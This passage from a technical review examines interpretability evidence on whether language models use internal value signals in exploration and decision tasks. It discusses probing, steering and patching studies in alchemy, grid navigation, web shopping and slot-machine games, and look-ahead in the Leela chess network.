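Pan and colleagues kept the best of 8,192 units in each layer of the 70B model, and the best of so many can look good by luck. If a unit is pure noise, its correlation with empowerment over $n$ independent cases is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$. The largest correlation among $m$ such units is roughly

$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

For 8,192 units, $2 \ln m$ is about 18.0. With 1,000 cases, the best noise unit would have a correlation of about 0.13. With 60 cases, the correlation would be about 0.55, as high as the reported peak for empowerment.

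This calculation assumes that the units are independent and their activities roughly normal, and the figure of 60 cases is only an illustration, so the result is not a finding about the study. The formula also overestimates the value when there are few cases, and a more exact value for 60 is just under 0.5. But the reported peak is the best of 80 layers as well as of 8,192 units, which would raise the value to a little under 0.6 if the layers were independent too.

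The data could contain few independent cases despite the many vectors. The 70B model found 25 elements on average, so a game of 500 trials yields thousands of vectors but only a few dozen different elements. If "water" has almost the same vector and almost the same empowerment each time it appears, its 500 appearances provide little more information than one. Several games in which the model found partly different elements might together provide 60 different elements.

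This problem is less likely to affect uncertainty, because uncertainty changes during a game as the model uses an element. Its correlation of 0.73 is also well above the noise values for 60 cases. For empowerment, the best evidence against luck is that switching off the unit in the 70B model lowered the weight on empowerment, which switching off a noise unit should not do. Switching off randomly chosen units at layer 72 would show how strong that evidence is. In the 8B model, switching off the empowerment unit changed very little, as expected of a noise unit. The simplest safeguard is to choose the unit using half of the elements and measure its correlation on the other half.

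### Layer 72 can still affect the choice

The third premise is that nothing the model computes after choosing can affect the choice. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. Later layers keep adding to the residual stream, so a choice that is readable at layer 1 can still change at layer 79.

Pan and colleagues' intervention suggests that such late changes happen. When they switched off the layer-72 unit in the 70B model, the model's choices depended even less on empowerment. That unit must normally influence some choices, unless switching it off caused general damage. If the model had fixed every choice at layer 1, switching off a unit at layer 72 would have made no difference. The result is hard to reconcile with the first and third premises together. This objection doesn't apply to the 8B model, where the same intervention had hardly any effect.

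Luo and Pan (2026) report something similar from other tasks in *Represented but Not Used*. (This is Liangming Pan, not the Lan Pan of the alchemy study.) They studied models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that moved around a grid or shopped on a simulated website. They learned how the models' hidden states change when the value of an action changes, then applied that change to the hidden states. This shifted the models' preferences between actions most consistently in the later layers, so those preferences could still be changed there.

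A defender could weaken "cannot" and say that the early layers build a lead that later layers rarely overturn. But then the models neglect empowerment because its contribution is small, not because it comes late. Suppose uncertainty puts one element ahead by 4 points in the first few layers, and empowerment moves the gap by half a point at layer 72. The first element is nearly always chosen. The result would be the same if empowerment added its half point at layer 5, because the contributions add up to the same total in any order.

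Timing could also matter because only eight layers come after layer 72. Within them, attention has to carry the information from the element's name to the last token, where the model must compare it with everything else there. If the information had been ready at layer 15, the model would have had 65 layers to use it. This version of the third premise seems the most defensible. Researchers can test it by back-patching, or copying a late-layer state into an earlier layer and letting the model continue from there.

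### Why reasoning models might play better

The fourth premise is that the order of the signals causes the poor exploration. Pan and colleagues support it with the scores of o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning. These models can put a result from their late layers into the text, where the early layers can use it on the next pass. They play better, as we would expect if lateness were the problem.

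They also differ from the other models in training and perhaps in knowledge. Players have published recipe lists for *Little Alchemy 2* online, and a model that has memorized more of these recipes will score higher regardless of the order of its signals. Brändle and colleagues' version with invented names and scrambled pictures would remove that advantage. It would also prevent models from using everyday knowledge, which makes empowerment easy to guess.

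Training by itself can change how a model explores. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) compares two ways of training models on bandit tasks, one that imitates an expert algorithm and one that rewards good results. Both improved on the base model, and the gains carried over to games six times as long. OpenAI and DeepSeek trained o1 and R1 heavily with reinforcement learning, so these models' better play could come from habits learned in training as well as from the extra text.

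Comparing one model with and without reasoning is more informative. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) does this with bandit tasks, and its results favour the claim. With thinking switched on, models did more directed exploration, which means trying options because their payoffs are uncertain, and lost less reward to poor choices. When the payoffs drifted over time, however, even the thinking models did almost no directed exploration. The support is also only indirect, because the Llama models were already doing directed exploration in the alchemy game but did not consider what an element could lead to.

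Newer models don't always explore better when they reason. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on choosing batches of experiments from seven datasets on subjects such as proteins and chemical reactions. The prompt included all earlier results. The models kept choosing candidates similar to those already tested and avoided the ones a statistical model was most uncertain about. Reasoning strengthened this tendency, even though the models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their reasoning texts. Explicitly instructing them to explore had no effect.

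Akke and colleagues then removed the history from the prompt, so the model could learn from the results only through a statistical tool. Its choices became about as uncertainty-seeking as those of Thompson sampling, a standard exploration algorithm, but its scores did not clearly change. The researchers call the original tendency "context-stickiness" and conclude that the models cannot look beyond the data in front of them, despite intending to. If so, poor exploration can come from what is in the prompt, and more thinking doesn't fix it.

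Pan and colleagues also put the trial history in every prompt, and their weaker models often repeated pairs that were already in it. Context-stickiness would explain those repeats but not the preference for rarely used elements, which is nearly the opposite of what Akke and colleagues observed.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) also used an alchemy game. In each of 144 trials, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe of two or four ingredients. Some recipes contained clues to others. People gradually learned several potions. Most models either kept making one they had already solved or did surprisingly badly, and step-by-step reasoning helped only a little. Repeating a solved potion isn't strictly a mistake, since nobody told the players to learn them all. Still, neither this study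 nor the one by Akke and colleagues fits the idea that extra reasoning reliably removes the obstacle to exploration.

### Rival explanations

Even if every signal appeared in the layers where Pan and colleagues found it, the Llama models could neglect empowerment for reasons other than early commitment. For each alternative explanation, the table gives a result that would distinguish it from early commitment.

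| Explanation | Result it predicts | Result early commitment predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Value absent: the model never works out which elements lead to many others | No readout recovers empowerment for new elements at any layer | A readout succeeds in the late layers |
| Present but unused: the model has the value but gives it little weight, early or late | Making the value available in early layers doesn't change the choices | Choices shift towards elements with high empowerment |
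| Computed, then overridden: the value affects the choice until later layers reverse it | At the last token, a more empowering element leads in the middle layers and then loses | The element the model finally picks leads from the early layers on |
| Context-stickiness: the history in the prompt draws the model towards what it has already tried | Replacing the full history with a short summary reduces the repeats and improves the choices | The neglect of empowerment remains |

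The first and last explanations could both be partly true, since a model might repeat old pairs because it has no better information to use. Early commitment is a specific case of a value being present but unused, in which the value goes unused because it comes too late.

A simple experiment would be to print each element's empowerment beside its name in the inventory, so that the number is available to the early layers. If a Llama model's play still didn't improve, computing the value too late is unlikely to be the reason. If its play did improve, the model might previously have computed the value too late or not at all, and a readout tested on new elements could help tell which. Printing the values and checking whether play improves also works on closed models, because it needs only the prompt and the replies.

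*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) uses a similar design for bandit tasks. Gemma 2 27B first had to write out a score for each option, combining the option's average reward with a bonus for uncertainty, and then act on the scores. Checking the arithmetic and the action separately shows whether a bad choice came from a wrong score or from failing to follow a correct one.

For the alchemy game, the evidence narrows the list only slightly. If the layer-72 unit is more than noise, the 70B model has some information about empowerment and uses it a little. The 8B results fit either a missing value or an unused one. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the layer result, or traced which element ranks highest at the last token as the model plays. Both Llama models are open, so other researchers could do either.

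## Values that can be read but do not decide the action

A model's choices may not reflect long-term value even when the model has a usable estimate of it. The model *represents* the value if a readout can recover it in a fair test, and *uses* the value if changing that representation, and little else, changes the choice. A value can also favor the right choice but be outweighed by a stronger influence.

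Luo and Pan call the gap between representing a value and using it *value–policy dissociation*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. The dissociation occurs when a readout ranks a better action first but the model takes a worse one. They looked for it because models kept getting stuck moving back and forth between two places, even though probes showed that the same models represented their surroundings accurately.

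### Action values in a grid and a shop

The study tested three open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on two tasks. In the first, the model has to reach a goal on a 5×5 grid within 24 steps, moving up, down, left or right. It observes only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists every cell observed so far as free or blocked, so the model doesn't have to remember anything. The 7B model reached the goal on 13 per cent of 1,400 maps and the 32B model on 58 per cent. In 81 per cent of its runs, the 7B model alternated between the same two actions at least once.

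The value of a move is minus the number of steps that remain after it. Luo and Pan count these steps along the shortest route on the map known so far, and treat cells not yet observed as free:

$$V(s,a) = -d_{M(s)}(s_a, g)$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $M(s)$ the known map, $s_a$ the cell that move $a$ leads to, and $g$ the goal. In one run from the paper, the goal is three cells above the agent, and the agent has just found that the cell directly above it is blocked. Moving left or right leaves four steps to the goal. Moving down leaves six, because the agent then has to come back up as well as go around.

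The baseline for the grid is Manhattan distance, which adds the rows and columns between a cell and the goal and ignores obstacles. In this example it gives 4 for left, right and down, so it doesn't show that moving down is a mistake.

The second task, WebShop, is a simulated shopping site. The model receives an instruction, such as to find a dual-band streaming media player for less than $340, and has 15 steps to search, click and buy. The reward runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how well the purchase matches the instruction. Nobody can compute the value of a click from a map here, so Luo and Pan estimated it. They took decisions where the model might click on more than one product, let the model continue 40 times from each click, and averaged the final rewards:

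$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{c=1}^{40} R^{(c)}(s,a)$$

This value depends on what the model does afterwards. Even a perfect product has a low value if the model usually fails to buy it, and the 32B model completed a purchase in only about half of its tasks.

In the grid, a linear probe predicted the values of all four moves from the vector at the last token of the prompt. In the shop, each product was represented by the average of the vectors at the tokens of its code in the list of allowed clicks. A linear classifier predicted which of two products was worth more from the difference between their averages. The shop's baseline was TF-IDF, which ranks products by the words they share with the instruction and gives rarer words more weight. Matching words is a large part of the shopping task, so TF-IDF does well, and the shop probes have less room than the grid probes to improve on a baseline.

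### Right readings, wrong moves

Luo and Pan then compared the probe's top choice with the model's actual choice at the same decisions.

| Task | Model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid | Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
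| Shop | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Shop | GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Shop | Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

In the grid, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34 to 58 per cent of decisions, and the reverse happened in no more than 2 per cent. Some of this asymmetry is unavoidable, because Luo and Pan fitted the probe to the correct values. The model can be right on its own only when the probe is wrong, which is about 2 per cent of the time.

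If missing values caused the model's errors, the probe should do worse on the decisions the model got wrong. In the shop, the probe picked the better product in 79 to 89 per cent of the cases where the model chose wrongly and in 77 to 83 per cent of those where the model chose correctly. In the grid, the probe was right on more than 95 per cent of the model's mistakes. So the information was about as easy to read when the model was wrong as when it was right.

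Luo and Pan kept only shop decisions where repeated sampling produced at least two different products, so the figures don't describe shopping decisions in general. This selection helps explain why the model picked the better product only about half the time. GPT-OSS-20B also writes some brief reasoning before it answers, and the probe uses its state from before that reasoning, which leaves a gap between the probe's reading and the model's action.

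### Does the probe work out the value itself?

The last token's vector contains the whole known map. Linear probes recovered the status of all 25 cells without error at 72 to 80 per cent of decisions. A sceptic could therefore argue that the model represents only the map and the probe computes the distances from it.

Detours provide a partial test. Luo and Pan trained another linear probe that takes one vector and predicts the remaining distance from every cell of the grid. On cells where a known obstacle makes the shortest route longer than the Manhattan distance, the probe's error was far below that of the Manhattan baseline. The probe for the four moves also ranked them correctly where Manhattan distance gives the wrong order.

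A linear probe can only add up its inputs, each with a fixed weight. Whether a blocked cell lengthens the route depends on where the agent and the goal are, and often on whether the next cell is blocked too. No fixed weight per cell can express this, so a linear probe on a list of blocked cells should miss many detours. The network must have already combined some of this information.

The detours rule out straight-line distance as the probe's shortcut, but the network still need not have planned a route. Its vectors have thousands of entries, each the result of many non-linear steps, and a probe can use whichever combinations of facts correlate with distance. Even a network with random weights would produce some useful combinations. The grid is also small, and a single blocked cell adds either two steps to a route or none, so a probe could predict distance fairly well from a few common patterns.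 Luo and Pan could have checked this by running the same probe on the raw map and on an untrained copy of the model, but they report neither control.

### Why the best reading direction can be a poor lever

If the model represents the correct value but takes an action that contradicts it, strengthening the value might correct the action. The obvious method, steering along the probe's direction, can fail even if the model uses the value, because the direction that best predicts the value differs from the direction in which the activations change when the value changes.

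Suppose a layer's vector has only two numbers. The first is $v + n$, where $v$ is how much better going left is than going right, and $n$ is the pull of a habit, such as repeating the last move. The second is $n$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $v$, so the best probe direction is (1, −1). But when only $v$ changes, only the first number changes, so the vector moves along (1, 0).

Now suppose the later layers go left if the sum of the two numbers is positive. A push along (1, −1) leaves the sum, and therefore the choice, unchanged, while a push along (1, 0) raises the sum. With $v = 1$ and $n = -2$, the vector is (−1, −2). The probe gives 1, which correctly favours left, but the sum is −3, so the later layers go right. The probe reads the value exactly, and the value does affect the choice, but the habit outweighs it.

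Luo and Pan's *Natural Value Transport* (NVT) estimates the second kind of direction. It starts from pairs of cases with a known difference in value, $\Delta v_i$, and a recorded difference in activations at layer $\ell$, $\Delta h_{\ell,i}$. It then fits a matrix $B_\ell$ that predicts the activations from the value, where a probe would predict the value from the activations:

$$B_\ell = \arg\min_B \sum_i w_i \lVert \Delta h_{\ell,i} - B\,\Delta v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda_B \lVert B \rVert_F^2$$

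The weights $w_i$ keep decisions that supply many pairs from dominating, and the last term penalises large entries in $B$. To favour one action over another, the researchers choose a change in value $\delta v$, compute the edit $B_\ell\,\delta v$, and add it to the activations with strength $\alpha$.

In the shop, each $\Delta v_i$ is a single number and the solution is simple:

$$B_\ell = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\Delta v_i\,\Delta h_{\ell,i}}{\sum_i w_i\,\Delta v_i^2 + \lambda_B}$$

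This is a weighted sum of the activation differences, with more weight on pairs that differ more in value. Each pair is two products offered at the same decision or, in the grid, two versions of a prompt that differ only in whether one cell is marked blocked or free. Luo and Pan kept a grid pair only if the change altered the remaining distance for some other move.

Luo and Pan then increased the strength of each edit and measured how much it raised the log-probability of the favoured action relative to the alternative. The probe edit had little effect at its own scale. That comparison is a bit unfair, because in the shop the probe edit is defined as only the part of the NVT edit that lies along the probe direction. When they made the probe edit as long as the NVT edit, it worked at some layers, but with no consistent pattern across tasks. NVT worked more consistently, mainly in the later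 layers, and neither random directions nor a scrambled version of NVT reproduced this.

The same split appears for concepts that have nothing to do with actions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

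Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average vectors of two classes, such as true and false answers, and $\Sigma_W$ describes how the vectors vary within a class. In the two-number example, a very small $\lambda$ gives the probe direction (1, −1), and a very large one gives (1, 0). Sadeghi and Becker compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to $\Delta\mu$ than those that worked best for probing.

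If steering along a probe's direction doesn't change a model's answers, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. This caveat applies to Xun's experiments on the Pythia models, where steering along the probe directions mostly changed the answers no more than steering along random directions did.

NVT has its own weakness in the grid, because its training pairs differ in whether a particular cell is blocked. The edit may therefore carry information about an obstacle to the later layers, as well as information that a move is worth less. Luo and Pan acknowledge that more than the value may change between the two prompts.

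### Better play, at a high dose

In the final test, while the models played, Luo and Pan used the probe to choose which action to favour and NVT to produce the edit.

| Task | Model | Runs | Result without steering | Result with steering | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (success rate) | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 24% |
| Grid (success rate) | GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 17% |
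| Grid (success rate) | Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 37% |
| Shop (mean reward) | Qwen2.5-7B | 671 | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42% |
| Shop (mean reward) | GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 | 0.458 | 17% |
| Shop (mean reward) | Qwen2.5-32B | 454 | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55% |

All six results improved. The 7B model's success rate in the grid more than doubled, and the share of its runs that contained a loop fell from 85 to 64 per cent. The six extra maps that GPT-OSS-20B solved could easily be due to chance. In the shop, the 32B model also made fewer invalid clicks with steering (6.2 per cent of actions, down from 9.7), which may account for part of its gain.

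The edits in the grid were much stronger than any natural difference in value. Each move on a grid changes the remaining distance by exactly one step, up or down, so the best and worst available moves differ by at most two steps. An edit of strength 1 is meant to produce a difference of one step. Luo and Pan used a strength of 12.5 for both Qwen models, about six times the largest difference that can occur, and 4 for GPT-OSS-20B.

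Even at this strength, most of the gap remained for the 7B model. An agent that followed the probe would have made the best move about 98 per cent of the time, but the steered model still failed on 70 of 100 maps. Luo and Pan also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the grid with the probe's highest-ranked legal move. If the unsteered runs didn't have the same correction, some of the improvement came from these replacements rather than from steering.

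### A readout that predicts the bet without moving it

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in a slot-machine game. Six models started with $100 and could stop at any time. The machine paid three times the stake 30 per cent of the time, so each bet lost a tenth of the stake on average. Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 0.4 per cent of games when every bet was fixed at $10, and in 72.3 per cent when it could choose how much to bet.

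Lee and colleagues used internal features of this model and Gemma-2-9B to predict what share of its balance each model was about to bet, which is a choice signal rather than a value. They first removed the variation that the current balance and round number could predict, then fitted a ridge regression on 200 sparse autoencoder features at layer 22 and tested it on new games. The regression explained 17 per cent of the remaining variation in Gemma and 11 per cent in Llama, which is modest but well above the result with shuffled labels.

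Next they tried to change the bets by editing six consecutive layers in each model, 16 to 21 of Gemma's 42 and 14 to 19 of Llama's 32, where the bet was also readable. They edited along two directions. One came from the readout, converted from features back into the model's own vectors. The other was the difference between the model's average state before the boldest quarter of its bets and its average state before the most cautious quarter, again adjusted for balance and round.

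| Model | Direction | Average bet after removing the direction, as a share of the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Bold minus cautious | Falls from 6.6% to 2.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Readout | Falls by 0.3 points (p = 0.44) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bold minus cautious | Falls from 21.1% to 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Readout | Falls by 1.9 points (p = 0.76) |

Adding the directions gave the same result. In Gemma, each unit of the bold-minus-cautious direction (3 per cent of the typical length of the layer's vectors) raised the bet by 4.6 per cent of the balance. The readout direction raised it by 0.8 per cent, no more than random directions of the same length did.

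Lee and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the direction that reads risk differs from the one that sets the bet. In their appendix, they fitted the same target with a ridge regression on Gemma's raw activations instead of sparse features, and steering along the new direction changed the bets. The average bet rose from 3.4 per cent of the balance at a dose of −2 to 20.6 per cent at +3. They didn't compare this run with random directions, but they attribute the earlier failure to change the bets to the sparse-feature fit. The raw activations therefore contain a readable signal that can change the bet, even though steering along the sparse-feature direction did not.

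Pan and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to find the choice unit at layer 1 of the alchemy model, and that unit may have no more influence than this readout had.

In another test, asking Gemma to set itself a target balance raised its average bet from 5.1 to 21.6 per cent. Lee and colleagues copied the layer 22 output from runs with that request into runs without it, and the bets stayed at 7 to 8 per cent. The request must therefore affect the bets largely through something this patch didn't copy.

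Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a gap that is harder to explain by the choice of direction. They built on the finding that people take more risk after an open loss, such as a fallen share they haven't sold, than after a settled one. In Gemma 3 4B, the difference between the average vectors for settled and open outcomes at layer 18 separated the two on new prompts. Sadeghi and Becker found this kind of direction to be good for steering.

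Yet steering along this direction didn't reliably change the model's bets, which could range from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. Pushing towards "settled" raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, and pushing towards "open" also raised it, by 12, although opposite pushes should have opposite effects. The median change was zero at every steering strength. Among matched prompts, larger shifts along the direction also didn't go with larger changes in the bet ($r = 0.07$). The model may not base its bets on this distinction, as its behaviour didn't follow the human pattern either. But Walsh and Barkett edited only one layer at one token, and about a quarter of the steered replies were unusable.

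### Prediction errors that Llama does use

In other tasks, interfering with value-like signals does change behaviour. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama 3 70B learns from rewards described in its prompt. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action, the algorithm computes a temporal-difference error and moves its estimate in that direction:

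$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The reward just received is $r$, the new situation is $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose the algorithm predicted 2 points from going left, received nothing, but reached a situation with a predicted 5 points. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is $0 + 4.5 - 2 = 2.5$, so going left was better than predicted although it hasn't produced any reward yet.

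In the first task, the model chose left or right twice, and only the second choice brought a reward. A player who considered only immediate rewards would have no reason to prefer either option at the first choice. The 70B model often learned the best route within 30 attempts, while the 8B model stayed at about chance. Q-learning also described the 70B model's choices better than a version that ignores future rewards (negative log-likelihood of 2,729 against 2,864, where lower is better), which suggests that the model took future rewards into account.

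Demircan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the model's 80 layers. The unit that best matched the temporal-difference error was in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58. When they set this unit to zero before each choice, the model scored lower and behaved less like Q-learning. Setting it to a strongly negative value also weakened the match between later layers and the Q-values.

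In a second task, the model watched a Q-learning agent move around a grid and predicted its next move. Switching off four units from layer 40 onwards, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the error, made the predictions clearly worse, whereas switching off control units hardly affected them.

The third task had no rewards. The model saw a random walk through a network of named points and predicted the next point. Switching off one unit in layer 64 reduced its accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. This drop is larger than it looks, because each point has about four neighbours and so even perfect knowledge of the network would give an accuracy of only about 25 per cent. However, the result concerns the structure of the network of points, not the value of an action.

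The controls were fairly lenient. Demircan and colleagues used the units with the lowest correlation with the error. These units may rarely be active, and switching off a rarely active unit changes little, whatever it represents. Equally active units with no relation to reward would have made a better comparison.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for similar signals in written reasoning. It estimates the expected reward at the end of each paragraph by sampling several completions, then trains a probe to predict the change from one paragraph to the next. The paper describes a small set of neurons that encode this change.

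Llama 3 70B is the immediate predecessor of the larger model in the alchemy study, and both have 80 layers. A signal connected with future reward was readable and influential at layer 34 in Llama 3 70B, while empowerment peaked at layer 72 in the alchemy model. Future reward was much easier to work out in Demircan and colleagues' tasks, which had only a few actions and stated every reward as a number in the prompt. In alchemy, the model has to infer what an element could lead to from what it knows about the world. Models of this size can evidently act on future value in some settings, so they are unlikely to be generally unable to use it in time.

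### Preferences read before there is a choice

A value that a probe reads while the model is making a choice might just reflect that choice. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* avoids this problem by reading the value from prompts that don't involve a choice.

The researchers first showed Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a story, and let it pick one to complete. From many such choices among 10,000 tasks they gave each task a score $\mu$, so that

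$$P(\text{A over B}) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal scores are equally likely to win, and a lead of 1 means winning 84 per cent of the time. They then gave the model each task alone and trained a linear probe to predict its score. It worked best at layer 31 of 62, with a correlation of 0.86 on new tasks. The correlation was still 0.82 when they tested the probe on a topic they had left out of training, compared with 0.35 for a probe on a general-purpose representation of the task's text.

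When the prompt stated that the model loved or hated cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese shifted with the model's choices ($r = 0.95$). The text of the tasks stayed the same, so the probe must have picked up more than their content. The model apparently forms something like a value for a task even without an alternative to compare it with.

At first this value seemed to have little effect on the choice. Adding the probe direction at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's shifted the choice by about 17 percentage points, and only for pairs where the model was already undecided. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, later repeated the experiment with new probes and steered at layer 23. The chance that Gemma picked the favoured task then ranged from about 1 to 99 per cent, depending on which way they steered,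 and random directions had no effect. The best layer for reading preferences in this experiment was 32, nine layers above the best layer for changing them.

The result did not carry over to Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe predicted preferences even better there than in Gemma, with a correlation of 0.94 against 0.87, but none of the steering methods that Gilg and colleagues tried had a comparable effect. They suggest that Qwen may respond differently to steering because only some parts of its network process each token. It is still unclear whether Qwen doesn't use the signal or a different steering method would have worked.

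### A poor choice without a late value

In the grid task, Luo and Pan's probes read the value of each move at the last token, and edits at that token in later layers could still change the move. Yet the models took a worse move at a third or more of their decisions. A model can therefore choose badly even when the value is readable and the choice is still open. This matters for the early-commitment explanation, because finding a readable value and a poor choice in the Llama models would not show that the order of the two caused the poor choice.

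Gemma's task preferences also show that a signal can be most readable well after the layers where it has the most influence, so the peak at layer 72 is a poor guide to when the Llama model uses empowerment, if it uses it at all.

NVT's effects in the later layers are weaker evidence against early commitment than they seem, because many of the edits were much stronger than any natural difference in value.

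The results on Gemma's preferences seem to fit early commitment better, since steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26 of 62 and faded after that. But Gilg and colleagues edited the task tokens, not the last token. Attention may already have moved the task information to later tokens by layer 26, in which case editing the task tokens after that layer would have no effect even if the choice between the tasks was still open.

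## Good answers that later layers overturn

In Pan and colleagues' explanation, a bad choice forms in the first layers and useful information emerges too late to change it. A network can also favour the better answer partway through and still output a worse one. Judged by its output alone, it looks just as short-sighted. The best-documented case is a network that plays chess.

### A chess network that looks ahead

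Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a search program, which tries out moves and replies, with a transformer, which gives every legal move a probability. The transformer can therefore pick a move in a single forward pass, without search. It has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and treats each of the 64 squares as a token that can attend to every other. The score of a move depends on the final vectors of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on.

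Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether that single pass takes future moves into account. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one winning first move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela could solve but a smaller version of it could not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The checkmate is the third move, counting each player's turn as one move. White's first move doesn't involve h4, so if h4 matters to the network's choice of that move, the network is probably taking the third move into account.

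For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the smaller network's. They then copied one square's vector from a run on the changed board into a run on the original board. At layer 10, copying the third move's landing square lowered the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from that square, the changed square and the first move's landing square, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

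An attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square. When Jenner and colleagues set the attention weight linking those two squares to zero, the log-odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing all 4,095 of the head's other weights at once had much less effect. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network.

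*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of the fifth and even the seventh move, though the seventh was hard to read. It also found that the network considers more than one line of play, since disturbing the squares of one line often made it choose another. How it does this depends heavily on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and no head stands out when the first three moves all land on different squares. Both studies used difficult tactical positions, so we can't tell from them how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play.

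### The move each layer would play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to read a move from every layer of the same network. Leela normalises the residual stream itself after every addition, so they couldn't skip straight to the last step. Instead, they zeroed everything that later layers would add, kept the normalisation, and passed the result for all 64 squares to the part of the network that scores moves. This readout has no trained parameters. A tuned lens would have been less suitable because it is trained to reproduce the final output, so it tends to hide where earlier layers disagree with that output.

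They then held a tournament between the layers. Each pair played 400 games, with each layer always playing the move it gave the highest probability. The table gives some of the resulting Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength.

| Readout after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
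| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Each layer's readout plays better than the one before it, and the last three layers account for three fifths of the total gain. By the usual Elo formula, the full network should score about 97 per cent against the readout from layer 13.

A layer that improves play on average can still make it worse in some positions. The full network solved 88.6 per cent of 10,000 general puzzles. In some of the puzzles it failed, an earlier layer had already ranked the right moves first. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Their figures imply about 450 of them, or roughly two in five of the network's failures. They found the same pattern in other Leela networks of different widths and depths.

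To study more forgotten puzzles, they applied Jenner and colleagues' filters to the Lichess puzzles and obtained 8,648 forgotten and 23,601 solved ones. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network, given the right first move, assigned each later winning move a probability above 50 per cent.

In one example, capturing on f1 with the queen forces mate in two. The probability of this move was 60 per cent after layer 11, 88 per cent after layer 12 and 31 per cent after layer 13. In the final output it was 6 per cent, and a quiet queen move to c8 had the highest probability.

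The same move already had 46 per cent after layer 0, when the network can hardly have worked out a checkmate. The move is a capture that gives check, and early layers often favour captures. Sandmann and colleagues count a puzzle as forgotten if any earlier layer ranked the right move first, so some of their cases may be lucky guesses of this kind.

### How much of the lead comes from look-ahead

They addressed this by repeating Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles. A probe could still find the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. In 86 per cent of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for patching, the third move's landing square had a larger effect than nearly all randomly chosen squares.

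A further experiment tested whether the intermediate layers needed this information to find the right move. It used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown signs of look-ahead and the right move was still on top after layer 13. Cutting the single attention weight in layer 12 removed the move from the top in 29.9 per cent of them, and also cutting the corresponding weight in a layer 13 head raised this to 44.4 per cent. Cutting the layer 12 head's other 4,095 weights instead removed the move from the top in 9.8 per cent.

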